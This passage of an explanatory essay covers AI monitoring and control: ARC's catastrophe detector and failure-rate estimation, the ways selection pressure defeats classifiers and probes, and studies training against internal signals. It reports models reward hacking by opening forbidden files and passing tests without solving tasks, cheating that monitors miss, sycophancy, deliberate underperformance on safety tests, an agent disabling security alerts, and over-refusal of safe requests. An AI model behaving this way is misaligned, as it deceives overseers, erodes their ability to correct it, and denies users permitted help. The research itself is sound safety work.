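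ARC has an algorithm that makes more accurate estimates than sampling random inputs does, for a simple type of network. But that accuracy is an average over networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything. An estimate would have to account for the structure in a trained network, and the researcher who wrote the overview says ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single interesting example of this. If the work succeeds, ARC first aims to use it to estimate how often a model would fail catastrophically.

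Work on mechanistic anomaly detection is now mostly on hold. According to the same overview, which gives only its author's opinion, nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Many of his colleagues still think this is possible, but he can't say how it would work and doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either. As of 2026, the third view has a clear aim and a few promising experiments with simpler methods, but no full method that anyone could test.

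Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes ARC's plan as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity, and he gives this less than an even chance. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers unnecessary. He still considers the plan the best single backup in case more conventional methods stop working. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

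## What happens when plans are selected against a classifier

The vault's owner has 200 plans that look good to her, of which 20 are sound and 180 are harmful. Suppose she gets a classifier, such as a probe, a reporter or an anomaly detector, that catches 95 per cent of harmful plans and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of sound ones. It rejects 171 harmful plans and one sound plan, which leaves 9 harmful plans and 19 sound ones. If she picks one of these 28 at random, it will be harmful about a third of the time.

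Without the classifier, the risk was 90 per cent, so the classifier helps a great deal. But the owner wants to know how often a plan that passes is harmful, which depends on the pool as well as the classifier. If the pool had contained 180 sound plans and 20 harmful ones, the same classifier would have let through 171 sound plans and one harmful one, a risk of 0.6 per cent.

To bring the risk down to 1 per cent in the actual pool, the owner can let through an average of only 0.19 harmful plans for every 19 sound ones. The classifier would have to catch nearly 99.9 per cent of harmful plans, missing no more than about one in 940.

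She could also add a second classifier with the original error rates. If its mistakes are independent of the first one's, on average 0.45 harmful plans and 18 sound ones will pass both, and the risk falls to 2.4 per cent. If both classifiers make the same mistakes, the risk stays at 32 per cent.

### Picking the highest score

These figures assume the search picks at random among the plans that pass. A search that ranks plans by the classifier's score can do much worse.

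Suppose the owner has the better classifier, which misses only one harmful plan in 1,000, but it scores the plans it misses as safer than any sound plan. If the search picks at random, the risk is just under 1 per cent, however large the pool. If it takes the plan with the highest score, it returns a harmful plan whenever the pool contains one that the classifier misses. The chance of this is 16 per cent with 180 harmful plans in the pool, 83 per cent with 1,800, and practically 100 per cent with 18,000.

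Testing might not reveal the flaw. Someone who tried the classifier on 500 harmful plans would have a 61 per cent chance of seeing no mistakes.

The example is deliberately unfavourable. If the missed plans had only just passed the threshold, choosing the highest-scoring plan would be safer than picking one at random. The owner cannot tell from the classifier's error rate which of these situations she is in.

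### Watching, filtering and rewarding

The selection pressure on a classifier depends on what people use its score for.

Developers can use a classifier only to monitor a model. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) proposes detecting *reward hacking* (getting a high reward without doing the intended task) by reading a language model's activations while it writes. If developers use the classifier's score only for monitoring, the score gives the model no incentive to produce outputs that the classifier gets wrong. The classifier should then make mistakes about as often as it did in tests, as long as the new cases resemble the test cases.

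Monitoring can become a form of selection if people act on the results. OpenAI tracks signs of misalignment during training and uses them to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. A developer who kept changing and restarting runs until the warnings stopped would be selecting for runs without warnings. But this selection pressure is weak, because a developer can compare only a few runs.

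People can also use the classifier to filter plans, rejecting those with bad scores and asking for others. The planner stays the same, so the classifier only has to judge plans the planner already tends to produce. But every retry gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. If a task has no sound solution and the classifier misses 5 per cent of harmful plans, there is an even chance that one will pass within 14 attempts and a 92 per cent chance within 50.

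Selection is strongest when the score is a training reward, because training makes the planner produce more of whatever scored well. Suppose one plan in 10,000 fools the classifier, and each round of training doubles the odds of producing such a plan. After 14 rounds, most of the planner's plans will fool the classifier.

If the classifier is a probe on the model being trained, training can also change the activations that the probe reads. The probe may then fail even on cases it used to get right. The SmartVault's owner can avoid this by training only the planner, since her probe reads the predictor's activations. She would lose this protection if a single network did both the planning and the predicting.

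### ARC's catastrophe detector

ARC's *Competing with sampling* starts from a simple scheme for training a model *M*, which turns an input *x* into an output *M*(*x*):

1. Developers build a catastrophe detector *C*, for example from several AI systems that carefully investigate each output. It gives a catastrophic output a score of 1 and any other output a score of 0.
2. They search for a distribution *D* of inputs on which the expected score, E[*C*(*M*(*x*))], is as high as possible.
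3. At the same time, they train *M* to make this expected score as low as possible.

If the detector is always right, the expected score is the probability of a catastrophe on an input from *D*. The developers keep looking for situations in which the model behaves badly and remove that behaviour through training.

ARC considers this a good starting point but describes two main difficulties. One is that a model more capable than the detector could find catastrophic outputs that the detector scores as 0. Training would then reward these outputs just as it rewards harmless ones.

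ARC hopes to deal with this through mechanistic anomaly detection. Developers would first make *C* robust enough that *M* could fool it only by deliberately working out how. They would then add an anomaly detector *A*, which gives a score of 1 when *C* reports no catastrophe for an unusual reason, and train *M* to minimise

E[max{*C*(*M*(*x*)), *A*(*x*)}].

An output now gets a score of 0 only if *C* classifies it as harmless for the usual reason. However, *A* would be under the same selection pressure as *C*, so it would also need to be very reliable. *Competing with sampling* outlines this part only briefly.

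The other difficulty would remain even with a perfect detector. To estimate the expected score, developers could run the model on random inputs from *D* and count the catastrophes, but this takes very long if catastrophes are rare. If the model fails once in a million inputs, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* samples is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

If one output in a million is a failure, a million samples give a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one, and about 3 million give a 95 per cent chance. To estimate the failure rate to within about 10 per cent, developers would need to see around 100 failures, which takes about 100 million samples. They would have to repeat this work as *M* and *D* changed. If the detector took a minute per output, checking 3 million outputs would take 5.7 years.

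Such a failure rate can still matter a lot, because a model that handled 100 million requests a day would fail on about 100 of them. ARC notes that the detector may take much longer to run than the model, so developers can't simply run it on every request.

ARC wants to estimate the failure rate from the model's structure instead. In its example, the detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If someone can show from the structure that the conditions are independent, the probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating it directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million. If the conditions always occurred together, though, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

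Developers may be unable to produce some dangerous inputs. For example, a model might behave catastrophically only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, the large number from the debate example. ARC wants to be able to train this behaviour out of the model even if nobody can factor the number.

Finding the explanation of a model's structure could take as much computation as training the model, doubling the total. ARC considers this a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe, though it is more than ARC hoped for in its 2021 report on ELK. In 2025 ARC made partial progress on a simple network in which training sets only the last layer's weights, but this network is still far simpler than a complete trained language model.

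OpenAI looks for rare failures in a more practical way, by giving AI auditors a lot of computation to change a model's tasks and surroundings, watch how it responds and adapt their next attempt. This can find failures that random samples would miss, but developers still won't know how often those failures would occur in normal use.

### Goodfire's experiments with training on internal signals

Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, has tested whether developers can use internal signals in training without losing the ability to monitor the model. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on image models and on language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

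In one experiment, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model had to combine numbers to reach a target. The prompt included a range that contained the target and an instruction not to open a file with the exact number. The model could succeed honestly because the target was always the lowest number in the range. Before training, it opened the forbidden file in about 15 per cent of attempts. Ordinary training raised this rate to 100 per cent within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared.

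The researchers then subtracted an internal score for cheating from the reward. The model almost stopped opening the file, and the share of honest solutions rose to between 96 and 98 per cent. Removing cheating attempts from the training data worked in only one of three runs.

The effect carried over to chess puzzles that the model had not trained on. Here, too, a forbidden file contained the solution.

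| Training on the number task | Opened the forbidden chess file | Solved the chess puzzle honestly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary reward | 99% | 1% |
| Cheating score from the model's own activations | at most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| Cheating score from a separate, unchanging model | at most 0.4% | 71% |

The researchers also measured how well the original probe still recognised cheating. At first it was right 98 per cent of the time, averaged over forbidden and permitted actions. In runs where gradient descent could lower the score by directly changing the activations that the probe read, its accuracy fell to 57 per cent after 150 updates. When the researchers used the score only as part of the reward, accuracy stayed between 87 and 90 per cent. In all cases, a newly trained probe was right at least 97 per cent of the time.

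Another experiment suggests that internal signals can help when no single training example looks bad. An OLMo model became more *sycophantic* (too ready to agree with users) after training on pairs of better and worse answers. A language model classified fewer than 1 per cent of the examples as sycophantic, and removing 30,000 suspicious pairs barely helped. Fel and colleagues instead penalised the model when its internal representation of sycophancy influenced which answer it preferred. The penalty prevented the increase in sycophancy and kept nearly all the benefits of the training. It also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

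With a reward based on an unchanging copy of the original model, harm scores on harmful requests fell from about 0.7 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the two models in this experiment also refused 14 and 20 per cent of safe requests, up from 2 per cent. After much longer training, they produced long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored low for harm but which nobody would want.

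Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that the models were about a 300th of the size of the most advanced systems. Fel and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the results hold in systems that large. They tried each setting for harmful requests only once, and they warn that longer training can damage a monitor that still works after a short run.

### Other evidence on probe rewards

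*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) supports Goodfire's more hopeful results. The researchers trained the model to behave better using only probes as the training signal, and retrained the probes as the model changed. Behaviour improved, and a new probe could still recognise the target property about as well as before. But when Fel and colleagues tested this method, the original probe became much less accurate, so its failure to flag bad behaviour would have been poor evidence that the model was behaving well.

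Goodfire's earlier project, *Features as Rewards*, used probe scores to reduce false statements and found that the probe still worked as a monitor. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that the effect on the probe depended on the training method. Training on preferences between answers could strengthen the probe's signal, but training on examples to imitate weakened it somewhat.

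A small student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy's *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (2026), had a much worse result. They used a probe that could identify correct arithmetic solutions almost perfectly in a 0.5-billion-parameter model. When they added the probe's score to the reward, the model's performance collapsed. They repeated the experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A probe's accuracy before training therefore does not guarantee that it will make a good reward.

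Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied this problem in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model earned 3 points if its program passed the tests and half a point if the program compiled, but a loophole let it pass without solving the task. The researchers penalised suspected cheating using either a probe or a language model judge. In most runs, the model still learned to cheat, sometimes in ways its monitor missed.

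They compared these monitors with artificial ones that made random mistakes. Suppose an artificial monitor is right 90 per cent of the time and deducts 3 points when it reports cheating. A cheat earns

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

points on average. The model solved about 35 per cent of problems honestly when cheating began to spread, so an honest attempt earns

0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

points. Honesty therefore pays better, and on these figures it continues to do so as long as the monitor is right more than 82.5 per cent of the time.

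Artificial monitors with 70 or 90 per cent accuracy did at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was the same or higher. Random mistakes, unlike mistakes that always occur in the same sort of case, have no pattern for a model to learn.

A second monitor may have the same weakness. In some runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43 per cent. The accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by between 30 and 34 per cent, which suggests that the judges' mistakes were far from independent. The researchers think stronger judges or better prompts might reduce this problem.

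A developer can also *screen* suspicious attempts, dropping them from the training data without penalising them. *Steering RL Training*, an earlier benchmark, found that penalties prevented more cheating than screening did, but inaccurate monitors damaged coding ability more when used for penalties. In the newer experiments, screening with a probe prevented measurable changes in the activations that the probe relied on, although some runs still ended in cheating. Heavier penalties suppressed more cheating, but in the most extreme setting, 40 per cent of runs degenerated until the model gave only wrong answers.

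Easier problems also reduced cheating. Without a monitor, the model learned to cheat in every run on hard problems but in only 60 per cent of runs on easy ones, presumably because it could earn more rewards without cheating. In a medical chat task, a better-designed intervention reduced how often the model agreed with patients' wrong diagnoses to the level of a model trained without the loophole.

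The results were less consistent when the model had to write biographies and could gain points by inventing facts. A strong judge suppressed the inventions, but a probe reduced them by only 9 percentage points. The probe had caught 68 per cent of the cheating in its own training data but only about 30 per cent of the cheating that emerged later.

This drop matters for interpreting Goodfire's results. Fel and colleagues tested their probes for cheating on attempts recorded before the training, so they measured how well the probes recognised old kinds of cheating in the changed model, but not how well they would recognise a new kind. Their evidence that the model stopped opening the forbidden file is stronger, because they could check this directly.

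The vault's owner has no such check, and she can retrain a probe only with labels from cases that people understand.

*Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a small arithmetic experiment in which the cheating that emerged was usually obvious from the answers. Hidden cheating almost never appeared, so training had little opportunity to reward it. This is reassuring about that experiment, but it means we can learn little from such tests about plans whose harm people cannot see.

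### Acting on an alarm that nobody can explain

In the owner's pool of 200 plans, the classifier raises 172 alarms, and 171 of them are correct. She can reject every plan that sets off an alarm and lose only one sound plan.

Rejecting everything is much less attractive if harm is rare. Suppose a company applies the same classifier to a million plans, of which only 100 are harmful. It will catch 95 harmful plans and wrongly flag nearly 50,000 sound ones, so about one alarm in 527 will be correct. The company will probably want a second check before it rejects so many sound plans.

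The owner can investigate an alarm by finding which part of the plan triggers it. If a single step in a 1,000-step plan is responsible, the owner can divide the plan in half, see which half still triggers the alarm, and repeat. Ten rounds are enough to find the step. An engineer can then examine it, even if the classifier's output includes no explanation. The method fails if the harm comes from several steps together, or if the classifier doesn't work on half a plan.

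Another approach, proposed in *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026), is an AI assistant that would translate questions about a model into code that people can run and check. For example, if people suspect that a model deliberately performs badly in safety tests, the assistant could write a program that gives the model 20 tasks with and without the label "safety evaluation". Another model would grade the answers from 0 to 10, and an average difference of more than 1.5 points would count as evidence of deliberate underperformance.

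This is still a plan for a system, and it needs a result that people can measure. In the vault example, a test that relied on the compromised camera would be no better than the original forecast.

Finding out why an agent set off an alarm can change how people respond. OpenAI describes an agent that disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, because it took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications. Someone who knew only that it had disabled the alerts might have suspected sabotage. Since the cause was a misunderstanding, a better response would probably be to give clearer instructions and protect the alerts from such changes.

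The owner could also retrain the planner to stop setting off the alarm. She should be most careful with this option, because training might remove whatever the classifier notices and leave the harm in place. A lack of alarms would then be weaker evidence of safety than before. Checking the planner with a second classifier that was kept out of training helps only if that classifier doesn't make the same mistakes as the first, and Wong and colleagues' results on judges give some reason to doubt this. Inspecting the actual vault, or a replica, would be a more independent check.

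### Correcting the classifier

People who want AI systems to explain their verdicts can argue that nobody can correct a classifier without knowing why it makes mistakes. Another Goodfire experiment illustrates this. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a drain, which is visible on the X-ray. In the training data, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did, so the classifier could do well by recognising the drain instead of the collapsed lung.

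The researchers tested the classifier on four groups of images, showing a collapsed lung, a drain, both or neither. In the worst group, it was right only 33 per cent of the time. They then asked a language model to describe what some of the classifier's internal features responded to. The descriptions identified drains and other misleading clues, such as heart-monitor leads and text at the edge of the image, which a verdict of "collapsed lung" would not have revealed. When the researchers penalised reliance on these features, accuracy in the worst group rose to at least 56 per cent, the level they got by training on balanced data.

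Defenders of the classifier view can reply that outcomes would have revealed the same problem. If doctors followed patients who had not yet received a drain, they would find that the classifier often missed the illness. Developers could then retrain it on these patients without anyone understanding the shortcut. They would check the new version against *held-out outcomes*, the results of cases kept out of training.

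The reply works only if the held-out data includes cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. If every patient with a collapsed lung in that data also had a drain, the faulty classifier would still get a perfect score. A hospital could probably collect enough cases without drains by including patients who had not yet been treated. If it knew about the drains, it would know which patients to look for.

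To be 95 per cent confident that her classifier catches at least 99.9 per cent of harmful plans, the vault's owner would have to test it on about 3,000 harmful plans and find no mistakes, which seems far more than is practical. The test plans would also have to resemble those her search produces when it selects for high scores, because ordinary examples might not reveal the mistakes that the search exploits.

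She could run the plans in replicas of the vault, with glass in place of the diamond, and send people in afterwards to check the result. This would reveal a theft or a broken camera without anyone explaining the plan. But if she used the results to correct the classifier, she would need new plans to test it, because it might have learned only the old cases. An explanation could save much of this work. If she learned that the classifier fails whenever the camera overheats, she could use one mistake to design tests for a group of plans.
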